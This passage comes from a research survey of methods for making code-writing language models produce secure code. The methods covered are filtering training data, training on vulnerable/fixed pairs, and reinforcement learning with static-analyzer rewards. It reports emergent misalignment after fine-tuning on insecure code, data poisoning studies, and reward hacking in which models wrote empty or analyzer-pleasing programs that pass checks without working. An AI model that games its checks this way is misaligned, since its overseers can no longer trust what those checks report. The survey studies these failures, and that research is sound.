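The models differed only on the database request. The full-data model put the username into the query with Python's string formatting. The filtered model used placeholders, but it repeated the condition on the username about ten times, so the query could not run as written. In three of the other pairs, neither program worked, and some of those programs repeated the same few lines dozens of times.

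The database result is what filtering should produce if it works, but only one of the five pairs differed, and a single difference would favor filtering half the time even if filtering had no effect. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak. Their experiment does little to support or undermine the larger one.

### How common flaws are in training data

The two experiments started from similar Python code, but Bandit flagged 6% of functions, while Semgrep found security problems in about 1%. The gap is partly due to what each tool counts as a security problem. For example, Xia and Alalfi list web requests without a time limit among the vulnerabilities that Bandit found, but the Semgrep rules that Improta and colleagues used classify them as a matter of good practice.

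Figures from other checks vary even more. In *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, Siddiq and colleagues (2022) scanned three Python datasets with PyLint, which checks style as well as errors, and found problems in 39% to 97% of the functions. The most common problems were bad indentation and overly long lines, as Improta and colleagues point out.

Researchers can find flaws without a scanner by looking through a project's history. If a later version of a file fixes a vulnerability, the earlier version presumably contained it. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, applied this idea to The Stack v2, a successor to the collection that Improta and colleagues used. They matched its files against World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public projects, and searched programmers' notes on later changes. They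 counted a change as a bug fix if its note contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". To find vulnerabilities, they searched the notes for CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which come from a public list of individual flaws in particular products, unlike the CWE catalogue of flaw types.

The smallest and most carefully cleaned edition of The Stack v2 has about 87 million files. About 10% of them had a newer version, and 14% of those newer versions came from a bug fix, so roughly 1.3 million files contained a bug that someone had already fixed. For 19,944 files, the fix mentioned a CVE number, with 6,947 different CVEs in total. The typical newer version dated from around June 2020, almost four years before the dataset appeared in 2024.

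Those 19,944 files are just 0.02% of the collection, but the method finds only flaws that somebody repaired and labelled with a CVE number. In the full edition of The Stack v2, 58% of files had never changed after their creation, so their history contains no evidence of whether they are secure. The method can also count sound files as flawed, because a programmer who repairs a vulnerability may edit several files at once, and Jahanshahi and Mockus treated every edited file as vulnerable.

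Prevalence figures range from 0.02% to 97% depending on the check used, so a figure means little unless the check is named. For security problems in Python functions, the two scanners give rates between about 1% and 6%, including false alarms.

### Filtering before pretraining

If pretraining is the main source of the flaws that survived in DeepSeek-Coder, the natural next step is to filter the pretraining data. No published experiment appears to have pretrained the same model with and without vulnerable code and compared the security of the code the two versions write. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* and others recommend filtering at this stage based on argument and on evidence from fine-tuning. Jahanshahi and Mockus wrote in early 2025 that the link between flaws in a dataset and flaws in a model's output lacked direct validation.

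In *aiXcoder-7B* (2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues describe a code model with 7 billion parameters, built by the company aiXcoder and Peking University and trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Before pretraining, they scanned their code with SonarQube, which checks for vulnerabilities as well as ordinary defects and poor style, and deleted the files it identified as problematic. The model did well on tests of code completion, solving 54.9% of HumanEval problems. But the researchers reported no security test and no second model trained on the unfiltered files, so the effect of the deletion is unknown.

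*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. It compares models that differ only in part of their pretraining data and are trained on the same number of tokens. Removing files with syntax errors, and then files with low scores from a linter (a tool that checks style and likely mistakes), raised the models' results on HumanEval. So this kind of comparison is feasible, and cleaner pretraining data can improve a model's code. However, the filters did not target vulnerabilities, and HumanEval does not measure security.

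There is also indirect evidence, from the mistakes that released models make in C. Programs in that language often reserve memory for a list like this:

```c
items = malloc(count * size);
```

If an attacker can make `count` very large, the product may exceed the largest number that its variable type can store. It wraps round to a small number, the program reserves too little memory, and later writes run past the end of it. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models consistently failed such tasks, and that explicitly telling them to guard against the overflow had no measurable effect. Across all tasks, asking for secure code improved results by an average of 4 percentage points. The paper attributes the memory flaw to public C code, most of which omits the check. This fits the theory that models imitate their training data, but only retraining a model on different C code could confirm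 it.

Filtering pretraining data could have a larger effect than filtering did in the fine-tuning experiment, because models learn most of what they learn about code during pretraining. But the effect could also be smaller. The conditions in Improta and colleagues' experiment favoured filtering, since the filtered functions were the last data the model trained on and closely resembled the test. A commercial model goes through several more stages of training after pretraining, and any of them could reintroduce flawed coding patterns. Pretraining collections also include tutorials and forum posts with snippets of insecure code, which a filter that scans only source files would miss.

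### Replacing flawed code

Deleting flagged functions also removes some sound security-sensitive code, because some flags are false alarms. Replacing a flagged function with a sound version keeps the example in the training data. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest using the project's own later version, which takes little work because the repair already exists. They note that a repair sometimes introduces a new bug.

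If a flawed example has no existing fix, a language model can write one. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rewrite functions with code smells (signs of poor design, such as needless complexity) while trying to preserve their behavior. After fine-tuning on a rewritten version of CodeSearchNet's Python functions, a model wrote code with fewer smells and got better at code completion and code search. The same approach could work for vulnerabilities, but this experiment did not test that, and a poor rewrite could hide a flaw from the scanner without removing it.

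Researchers can also write secure examples by hand. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) started with ten unfinished programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, each prone to a particular CWE when completed. They wrote several secure completions of each program, checked them with CodeQL, and fine-tuned commercial and open models on them. In their test, fine-tuning removed more weaknesses than any of three methods that only changed the prompt.

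This is weaker evidence for clean training data than it appears, because the fine-tuned models were tested on the same ten programs whose secure completions they had just learned. It shows that models can learn a set of secure answers, but not that they would write secure code for other tasks. Some repairs also created new weaknesses, often because the code added to clean up user input did not check it properly.

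### Adding flawed examples

If flawed training data causes flawed output, adding more of it should make the output worse. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, an earlier study of data poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the data that a developer will train on. They fine-tuned models on small datasets containing different shares of vulnerable functions. Improta and colleagues summarize the result as a more than linear increase in vulnerable output as the share of vulnerable training examples grew, so doubling that share would more than double the rate of vulnerable code.

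A steadily increasing effect is better evidence of cause than a single before-and-after comparison. It is a large assumption that the same curve would hold for filtering, where it would mean that halving the share of flawed examples cuts flawed output by more than half. The training sets had fewer than 700 functions, and the researchers built them to imitate an attack. In a set that small, a few dozen vulnerable functions can make up much of what the model learns about a task. In the 4.4 million functions of the later experiment, accidental flaws were scattered among a great deal of sound code. Removing everything Semgrep flagged, including all the security problems it could find, reduced security findings by less than half.

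### Misbehaviour outside coding

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this in *Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning several models on conversations in which the assistant's answers contained vulnerable code. According to a follow-up, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

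In the comparison groups, models fine-tuned on secure code did not develop the problem, so it was not a side effect of fine-tuning on code in general. Models that learned from insecure code presented as educational did not develop it either, so the flaws alone cannot account for the change. A plausible interpretation is that an assistant who slips a vulnerability into an answer looks careless or malicious, and the model learns to act like that kind of assistant. When a teacher requests the same code as an example for a class, providing it implies nothing bad about the assistant.

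In later work, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the same pattern under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Soligo and colleagues (2026) offered a reason for the pattern in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples might learn to misbehave only on that topic or to misbehave in general. They found that general misbehaviour fitted the training examples better and was harder to disrupt with small changes to the model. They could get a model to learn the narrow version only by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

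This result gives developers who choose fine-tuning data a reason to remove vulnerable answers even if they care little about code security. It is less clear whether the result matters for ordinary public code. Betley and colleagues deliberately collected vulnerable answers from an assistant, whereas Semgrep found security problems in about 1% of the public Python functions, and programmers had introduced those problems by accident and outside any conversation. Improta and colleagues asked their models only about code, so their experiment cannot show whether such a small share of flawed code has this kind of effect.

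Where training data is dangerous, filtering may not remove the danger. Research from late 2026 shows that training data can still do harm after passing a safety screen (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*) or being diluted with clean examples (Clarke and colleagues, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*).

### Recognizing flaws after filtering

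Filtering might also have a drawback. Developers use language models to review code as well as write it, and a model that has never encountered an SQL injection may be worse at spotting one. It might even be worse at avoiding one, if learning why it is dangerous to paste user input into a query helps a model choose a placeholder instead. Neither Improta and colleagues nor Xia and Alalfi tested whether their filtered models could still recognize flaws, so there is no direct evidence on this point.

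Models trained on unfiltered data have some of this ability. *Broken by Default* reports that five models caught the problem in 70 of 89 cases (79%) when asked to review vulnerable code they had written. GPT-4o caught 12 of 18, and Mistral Large caught all 17. The 79% rate is close to the 70% that Sun and colleagues measured in coding agents. But these figures cover only vulnerable code, so they don't measure false alarms.

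*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) tested models on vulnerable functions and their secure counterparts, scoring each group separately. When simply asked, the Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and Claude models could not reliably detect vulnerabilities, and larger models were only slightly better. All of these models had presumably learned from large amounts of flawed public code. Exposure to flaws is evidently not enough to teach a model to detect them, perhaps because nothing in the data marks which code is flawed.

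A filter would also leave much of a model's knowledge about vulnerabilities intact, because it would miss many flawed programs and keep the security manuals, CVE entries and textbooks that explain in English how an SQL injection works. The risk of losing this knowledge is probably small when only fine-tuning data is filtered, since the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. The risk would be greater for a thorough filter applied before pretraining, particularly if it also removed tutorials that show insecure code to warn against it.

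Researchers could show Improta and colleagues' two models the same flawed and repaired functions and compare how often each model distinguishes the flawed ones from the repaired ones. If the model trained on filtered data did worse, developers could keep the flawed examples and label them as flawed, so that the model learns to recognize a pasted query without learning to write one by default.

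## Training on flawed examples labelled as flawed

Deleting a flawed program means the model can't learn what to avoid by comparing it with its repaired version. Several methods keep both versions and train the model to favour the repair. These methods need pairs of programs that do the same job and differ only in security, and a loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) that treats the two versions differently.

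### Pairs from security fixes

The project histories that Jahanshahi and Mockus searched for repaired flaws are a natural source of such pairs. Each recorded change, called a commit, includes the code before and after the change and the programmer's note. To build SVEN, described in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), He and Vechev checked three published collections of security commits by hand and found that many labels were wrong. One commit that only renamed a directory was labelled as the repair of a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker read files outside a permitted folder, because its note contained words such as "path" and "fix".

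The manual check left 803 pairs in Python, C and C++, covering nine CWEs. SQL injection was the largest group, with 204 pairs. Training on these pairs gave better security and correctness than training on about 19 times as many unchecked samples.

A year later, He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, automated the search for pairs of vulnerable and fixed code to train their method, SafeCoder. They started with 145 million commits and filtered them by keywords in the commit messages and by the size of the change, which left 150,000. CodeQL could analyze 25,000 of the projects, and in 1,211 cases it reported a vulnerability before the commit and none after. Two CWEs dominated these cases, so the researchers rebalanced and cleaned the set, leaving 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs in six languages. GPT-4 then wrote a request for each pair, describing what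 both versions do without mentioning security. Together with SVEN's pairs, this made 1,268 training examples.

### The tokens that carry the signal

The customer lookup shows how little a security fix can change. Lines marked with a minus sign belong to the flawed version and lines with a plus sign to the fixed one:

```diff
 def find_customer(cursor, email):
-    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
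-    cursor.execute(query)
+    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?"
+    cursor.execute(query, (email,))
     return cursor.fetchall()
```

The two versions are mostly the same. The fix replaces `'" + email + "'` with `?` and adds `, (email,)`. SafeCoder finds these differences automatically and gives each program a mask, a list with a 1 for every changed token and a 0 for every other token. On average, about 9% of the tokens in its training pairs are changed.

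The model then trains on both versions with two losses:

```text
loss on fixed version  = − sum of  mask × log P(token)
loss on flawed version = − sum of  mask × log(1 − P(token))
```

`P(token)` is the probability the model gives to a token, given the request and the code before it. Suppose the model has just written `email = ` inside the query, and gives a probability of 0.6 to the quotation mark that begins the pasted version and 0.3 to the question mark. The loss on the fixed version is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and the loss on the flawed version is −log(1 − 0.6), or 0.92. If training lowers the probability of the quotation mark to 0.05 and raises that of the question mark to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11 on the fixed version and 0.05 on the flawed one. Tokens such as `SELECT` and `return` have a mask of 0, so they add nothing to either loss.

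Without the mask, the loss on the fixed version would make `return cursor.fetchall()` more likely, while the loss on the flawed version would make the same line less likely.

Masks work less well when the flaw is an omission. If a programmer repairs the invoice function by adding an authorization check, all the changed tokens are in the fixed version, so the flawed version has none to penalize. He and Vechev had this problem with fixes that only add characters, so for flawed programs they masked whole changed lines instead of single characters.

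The two methods also differ in what they train. SVEN leaves the original model unchanged and learns two prefixes, short sequences of numbers that the model processes before the code. The secure prefix steers the model towards fixed code, and the vulnerable prefix steers it towards flawed code. A further loss penalizes departures from the original model's probabilities on tokens that are the same in both versions. SafeCoder adjusts the model itself during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. It mixes the security pairs with a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers, so the model learns general skills and security together.

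### The first results

The secure prefix raised the security rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model from 59.1% to 92.3%, but lowered the share of HumanEval problems it solved on the first attempt from 14.0% to 11.7%. SafeCoder raised the security rate of six models to around 90%, from between 59% and 70% with ordinary instruction tuning. CodeLlama-7B's rate, for example, rose from 66.6% to 91.2%, while its HumanEval score fell from 36.8% to 35.9%. Jingxuan He and colleagues concluded that SafeCoder improved security with almost no loss of usefulness.

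Both experiments used CodeQL to grade security and discarded programs that did not compile or parse. SafeCoder had also used CodeQL to choose many of its training pairs, so it may have learned to avoid mainly the flaws CodeQL detects. Both experiments measured correctness on HumanEval and similar tests, whose problems are unrelated to the security tasks, so they did not measure how often the code for the security tasks worked.

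SafeCoder's benefit was also mostly limited to the CWEs in its training data. On other CWEs, it raised Mistral-7B's security rate from 57.7% to 67.4%, but the rates for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2 barely changed and StarCoder-1B's fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. The models seem to have learned particular repairs more than how to write secure code in general.

### Pairs written by models

Getting only 465 pairs from 145 million commits is a serious limit. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, avoided this limit by having models write the pairs. They combined ordinary programming requests with descriptions of CWEs to create tasks likely to produce a particular flaw. The model they wanted to improve then attempted each task. When a static analyzer flagged an answer, they told the model what was wrong and asked for a repair, and they kept the repairs that passed the analyzer.

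ProSec learns from these pairs through preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Its loss, SimPO, compares whole programs:

```text
score(program) = β × average log P(token) over the whole program
loss = − log σ( score(secure) − score(insecure) − γ )
```

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants that the researchers choose. The loss falls as the secure program's score rises above the insecure one's.

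Training only on such pairs can make a model add security code where it does harm. For instance, a program that prints text to a terminal should not escape it for HTML, as a web page must. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs for ordinary requests, in which the ordinary answer is labelled as better than the security-hardened one.

In their experiments, keeping fewer of these ordinary pairs reduced both the share of programs the analyzer flagged and the share of problems the model solved in a separate coding test. With 10% of the pairs, the analyzer flagged 5.9% of the model's programs and the model solved 15.3% of the problems. With 30%, the analyzer flagged 27.5% and the model solved 42.1%, so the analyzer's results alone would have favored the model that solved fewer problems.

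In the main experiment, ProSec cut the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that a static analyzer flagged from 52.0% to 26.0%. The same training with SafeCoder's pairs cut it only to 40.3%. Scores on two general coding tests rose slightly. The security tasks came from CyberSecEval, and the analyzer that graded the results also selected the training pairs.

### How a whole-program loss dilutes the difference

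*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) argues that a loss like ProSec's spreads its effect over too many tokens. SimPO's score weights every token equally, so the model can widen the gap between the secure and insecure programs' scores without learning the repair. For example, it can lower the insecure program's score by making `return cursor.fetchall()` less likely after a query with the email address pasted into it. The model would still be just as likely to paste the address into the query.

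Averaging causes another problem when the programs differ in length. Suppose the secure version has 110 tokens, the insecure one has 100, and both begin with the same lines. Each token in those lines counts for 1/110 of the secure version's score and 1/100 of the insecure one's. The loss therefore falls slightly if the model becomes less likely to write those lines, even though they have nothing to do with the flaw.

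The paper's alternative, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), applies the mask to preference training. Only tokens that differ between the two programs count towards the comparison. LPO adds a small amount of ordinary training on the secure program's remaining tokens so that the model keeps writing coherent code. GPT-4o wrote the training data, which consists of 9,987 Python pairs covering 431 CWEs. For each task, the model also learns to explain the likely flaw and its repair before it writes the code.

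CodeQL and Bandit flagged the following shares of the programs StarCoder2-7B wrote for SecurityEval, a set of Python tasks that tend to produce vulnerable code. HumanEval-X is a version of HumanEval.

| Training of StarCoder2-7B | Programs flagged | HumanEval-X problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Secure versions only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Pairs, whole-program loss (SimPO) | 32.0% | 38.3% |
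| Pairs, masked loss (LPO) | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Pairs, masked loss, no ordinary training on other tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |

Adding the insecure versions with a whole-program loss was no better than training on the secure versions alone. With the mask, the share of flagged programs fell by another 20 percentage points. In the last row, the model with the fewest flagged programs was also the worst at programming, the same problem that Xu and colleagues found. The paper reports that, without the extra training, models tended to produce incoherent or unparseable code, in which analyzers find no flaws.

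LPO also helped with types of flaws the model had not been trained on. After the researchers removed examples of every CWE covered by SecurityEval and another test from the training data, the analyzers flagged only 16.6% of programs on SecurityEval. This was much better than SafeCoder's result on unseen CWEs, though the two experiments used different models and tests. The researchers did not run functional tests on the security tasks, and CodeQL and Bandit had also guided GPT-4o's corrections to the training data.

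The dilution is sometimes less severe than this table suggests. ProSec used a whole-program loss and still roughly halved its flagged share, possibly in part because its pairs came from the model being trained rather than from GPT-4o.

### Later re-runs

In February 2026, Wu and colleagues compared SafeCoder and ProSec with their own reinforcement learning method, SecCoderX. They checked whether the code for the security tasks worked, which the original experiments had not done. On CWEval, they scored each program's functionality as the share of unit tests it passed. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how well each program met the request. Their joint score is the average functionality score across all programs, with insecure ones counted as zero. It is more lenient than the joint rate because a secure program that only partly works earns partial credit.

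The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

| | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure on CyberSecEval (static analyzer) | 61.5% | 67.9% | 69.3% |
| Secure on CWEval (tests) | 33.6% | 19.5% | 27.4% |
| Average functionality score | 57.3 | 40.4 | 37.2 |
| Average joint score | 32.5 | 20.2 | 20.5 |

The static analyzer found fewer flaws after either kind of training, as it had in the original papers. But the model wrote worse code for these tasks, and the joint score fell by more than a third with both methods.

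Broken programs explain only part of SafeCoder's loss. On CWEval, dividing the joint score by the functionality score gives a rough measure of how much of the working code was secure. This share fell from 55% for the original model to 39% with SafeCoder and 51% with ProSec. On CyberSecEval, however, it rose slightly with both methods, from 59% to about 62%.

The CodeLlama-7B results help explain why the original experiments did not detect the damage. They show that a model can get worse at the tasks its training targets without scoring lower on a general coding test. SafeCoder raised the model's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, from 26.0% to 34.9%, but its average functionality on the security tasks fell from 39.4 to 30.9. With ProSec, the HumanEval+ score did not change, but functionality on the security tasks fell by almost half, to 20.7.

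Wu and colleagues stood to benefit from weak results for the older methods, and they had to train the ProSec version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B themselves. Their choice of models may also have put SafeCoder at a disadvantage, because they tested models that had already been instruction-tuned, and He and colleagues had said that SafeCoder does not address that case. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeCoder lowered the HumanEval+ score from 79.9% to 62.1%, so it probably undid some of the developers' earlier training. This objection is weaker for CodeLlama-7B, which was used in the original SafeCoder experiments and whose joint score still fell from 20.0 to 17.2.

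A separate group, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), reported a similar pattern the same month in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. With SafeCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's strict joint rate on CWEval fell from 28.9% to 19.2% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 43.5% in Python, while its security rate on CyberSecEval rose from 61.9% to 70.8%. This group was also promoting its own method, and CWEval is small. The C and C++ figures are consistent with 52 tasks, which would make the drop about five programs. However, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an audit of several such methods, found an even wider gap for SafeCoder. CodeQL rated 64.8% of its programs secure, but only 3.0% were both secure and functional.

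### Training to find and repair flaws

Quan and colleagues' method, SRCode, instead begins by giving the model vulnerable code and training it to identify or repair the flaw. The vulnerable code is part of the question, so the model never practises writing it. This stage alone raised the joint rate on CWEval from 28.9% to 32.7% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 47.8% in Python. These gains amount to only a few programs, but SafeCoder showed losses on the same tasks.

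The next stage applies the idea behind masks to reinforcement learning. Another model marks the tokens that make each generated program secure, such as a check on input size. Those tokens get an extra reward, while a program with a vulnerability gets a penalty spread over all its tokens. With both stages, the joint rates reached 38.5% and 54.2%, compared with 26.9% and 45.8% for standard reinforcement learning, which lacks the token-level rewards.

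### Deleting and labelling compared

No published experiment appears to have taken one set of data, deleted the flawed programs for one copy of a model, labelled them for another, and then tested whether the two copies write code that is both working and secure. He and colleagues came close when they removed parts of SafeCoder one at a time. CodeQL gave these security rates:

| Security training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
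|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| Both versions, all tokens | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fixed versions only, changed tokens | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Both versions, changed tokens | 92.1% | 90.9% |

Penalizing the flawed versions added 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 12 for Phi-2. Training on the fixed versions alone is not quite the same as deleting the flawed ones, because SafeCoder needs the flawed versions to work out which tokens changed. Deleting them would remove this mask of changed tokens as well as the penalty, and He and colleagues did not test training without either.

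The LPO experiment includes a model trained on whole secure programs, and training on masked pairs did better by 20 points. Even that model learned something about the flaws from the written explanations.

Two later comparisons found little or no advantage in using the flawed versions. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared SVEN with ordinary fine-tuning, using training data from the same source. Across four models and three languages, ordinary fine-tuning produced secure code 67.8% of the time and SVEN 64.0%. However, the two methods differ in more than their use of labels, because they train different parts of the model.

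Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models, with 31 billion and 26 billion parameters, on good answers alone and on preference pairs. The training was meant to improve several kinds of code quality, including security. In each case, the model generated four answers per task and a ranker chose one.

| Joint rate | Good answers only | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, CWEval | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, CWEval | 55.8% | 56.4% |
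| Gemma 4 31B, BaxBench | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, BaxBench | 37.6% | 35.9% |

The differences are smaller than the margins of error Kadam reports, about 4 points for BaxBench and 7 to 8 for CWEval. The preference loss covered whole programs, so this result is consistent with the LPO paper's finding that pairs add little without a mask. But the evidence in favour of masked pairs comes from static analyzers, which the re-runs show can be misleading.

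Labelling also requires more than deletion, because a filter only needs a detector to flag the flaw, while a labelled pair needs a correct repair. A bad repair can do more harm than a flaw that a filter misses. If the repair only replaces string concatenation in a SQL query with string formatting, and the detector passes it, training on the pair teaches the model to prefer a query that is still open to SQL injection. A masked loss then concentrates the training on the changed tokens.

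A few bad repairs may do little harm. When GPT-4o wrote the LPO pairs, the analyzers initially flagged 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs and 30.7% of the programs written by a model trained on them. One round of corrections reduced these rates to 12.7% and 11.4%. Deleting the remaining faulty pairs did not lower the second rate further (11.7%). These figures count only repairs that the analyzers recognized as faulty, and the same analyzers graded the trained models.

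## Reinforcement learning with static analyzers as the reward

Unlike training on labelled pairs, reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct repair for every flawed program. Using a static analyzer to detect flaws also removes the need for security tests for each task.

REAL, which Yao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, bases its reward on both a static analyzer and unit tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on each part of the reward alone. They used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

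### How REAL scores a program

Yao and colleagues wrote their own detector after finding CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on one of their sets of security tasks. Like CodeQL, it uses data-flow analysis. It follows the order of statements, so it can stop treating a variable as user input once the program has overwritten it. But it does not distinguish between separate calls to the same function. If a program passes user input to a helper function in one place and a fixed value in another, the detector may treat both calls as dangerous.

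The researchers accepted such false alarms so that the detector would miss fewer flaws. A false alarm can do less harm in a reward than in a filter, because the model can often write the code in a plainer way that the detector accepts, unless the task requires the flagged code.

The detector covers 18 CWEs, including missing authorization and incorrect authorization. The paper does not explain how tracing data could reveal an authorization check that isn't there, and it gives no precision or recall for the detector.

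The reward combines the detector's verdict with the results of the unit tests:

```text
reward = α × (1 if the detector finds no flaw, otherwise 0)
         + (1 − α) × (share of unit tests passed)

reward = −1 if the program does not run
```

The constant α sets the relative weight of security. The paper describes the two scores as averaged, which means α is 0.5. With that weight, four answers to the customer lookup task would score as follows:

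| Answer | Detector alone | Detector and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a placeholder, returns the right record | 1 | 1 |
| Pastes in the address, returns the right record | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty program | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crashes | −1 | −1 |

When the detector alone determines the reward, an empty program scores as high as the best answer and is much easier to write. If a model's real attempts pass the detector 40% of the time, they get an average reward of at most 0.4, while an empty program gets 1 every time. Training therefore pushes the model towards empty programs, which happened in the researchers' early experiments.

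Adding the tests halves the empty program's reward, but it still ties with a working lookup that is open to SQL injection. (This assumes that the scoring software treats an empty program as one that runs and fails its tests. If it counts as a crash, it scores −1.)

### From scores to a changed model

REAL updates the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and what matters for each program is the difference between its actual and predicted reward, called the advantage:

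```text
advantage = reward − predicted reward
ratio     = P_new(token) / P_old(token)
objective = min( ratio × advantage,
                 clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )
```

Training adjusts the model to increase the objective, which makes the tokens in a program more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The clip limits each step, so with ε at 0.2, a typical value, raising a token's probability by more than 20% before the model writes new programs doesn't increase the objective further. REAL also applies a small penalty for departing from the original model.

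Training makes the two answers that tie at 0.5 more or less likely depending on their advantage. If the predicted reward is 0.3, both have an advantage of +0.2, so injectable and empty programs become more likely. If the predicted reward is 0.6, both have an advantage of −0.1 and become less likely. The combined reward therefore discourages half-right answers only once the model does well enough for its predicted reward to exceed 0.5.

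The original 7-billion-parameter model was below that point on SecCodePLT+ and above it on SafeSQL, the two security test sets. On SecCodePLT+, 39% of its programs passed the detector and 30% passed all their tests, for an average reward of about 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.76 on SafeSQL. Both figures ignore partial credit for tests and the penalty for crashes. At the start of training, an empty program would have beaten the model's average attempt on SecCodePLT+. But an instruction-tuned model rarely writes an empty program, and PPO can only reinforce programs that the model produces.

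Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them would give both half-right answers a score of zero, but a model would then learn nothing from tasks where it never gets both halves right.

REAL also gives one reward to the whole program, so tokens unrelated to security share the credit, as they do with ProSec's whole-program loss. Quan and colleagues address this problem with token-level rewards.

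### Results on the detector's own scale

SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks in Python. SafeSQL has 339 and 85, which GPT-4.1 produced by varying programs that the researchers had written. For comparison, Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on secure reference solutions to the training tasks. These are the results for the largest model:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on secure solutions | REAL |
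|---|---|---|---|
| **SecCodePLT+** | | | |
| Passes all tests | 29.9% | 86.6% | 75.6% |
| No flaw found | 39.0% | 51.2% | 82.9% |
| Joint rate | 11.0% | 46.3% | 61.6% |
| **SafeSQL** | | | |
| Passes all tests | 64.7% | 81.2% | 85.9% |
| No flaw found | 88.2% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Joint rate | 58.8% | 72.9% | 85.9% |

On SecCodePLT+, REAL raised the number of working programs with no detected flaw from 18 to 101 of 164, compared with 76 after fine-tuning. Part of the gain came from writing more programs that work. The original model wrote 49 working programs, 37% of which passed the detector, and REAL's model wrote 124, 81% of which passed. If the pass rate had stayed at 37%, only about 46 of the 164 programs would have both worked and passed.

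The fine-tuned model learned from secure solutions and wrote more working programs than REAL's model, yet the detector flagged almost half of its output. The fine-tuned model may have learned the format of the tasks faster than the practices that made the solutions secure. Alternatively, the detector, which allows some false alarms, may also flag some of the reference solutions. In that case, part of REAL's lead in security comes from learning what this detector accepts. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by running the detector on the reference solutions, but they do not report doing so.

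With the smallest model, fine-tuning had a higher joint rate than REAL on SecCodePLT+, 45.7% against 39.6%. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited ability, since reinforcement learning can only build on good programs that the model already writes some of the time. On SafeSQL, REAL was ahead at all three model sizes. The paper gives one figure per model with no margin of error, and the test tasks come from the same collections as the training tasks.

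In one SafeSQL example, the smallest model at first pasted user input into the query and joined two conditions with AND where the task required OR. Later it used placeholders but still joined the conditions with AND, and it got both right only towards the end of training. The security score levelled off earlier than the test score. This makes sense for SafeSQL, where using placeholders satisfies the detector on most tasks but each task needs its own query.

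They also used the method with MyPy, a tool that checks Python programs for missing or inconsistent type annotations. The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed both MyPy and their tests rose from 11% to 62%. Type annotations have little to do with security, so this result suggests the training improves a model on whatever its checker measures.

### Rewarding only tests, or only security

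To see what each half of the reward contributes, Yao and colleagues trained models on each half separately. Their percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model on SafeSQL translate into these numbers of programs:

| Outcome | Original model | Tests only | Detector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no flaw found | 50 | 3 | 54 | 73 |
| Works, flaw found | 5 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not work, no flaw found | 25 | 2 | 31 | 12 |
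| Does not work, flaw found | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Security rate** | **88.2%** | **5.9%** | **100%** | **100%** |
| **Joint rate** | **58.8%** | **3.5%** | **63.5%** | **85.9%** |

Rewarding the model only for passing tests nearly eliminated secure code. The original model wrote 55 working programs, of which the detector flagged 5. After training, the model wrote 74, of which the detector flagged 71. The smaller models changed in the same way, with security rates falling from 46% to 8% and from 54% to 5%.

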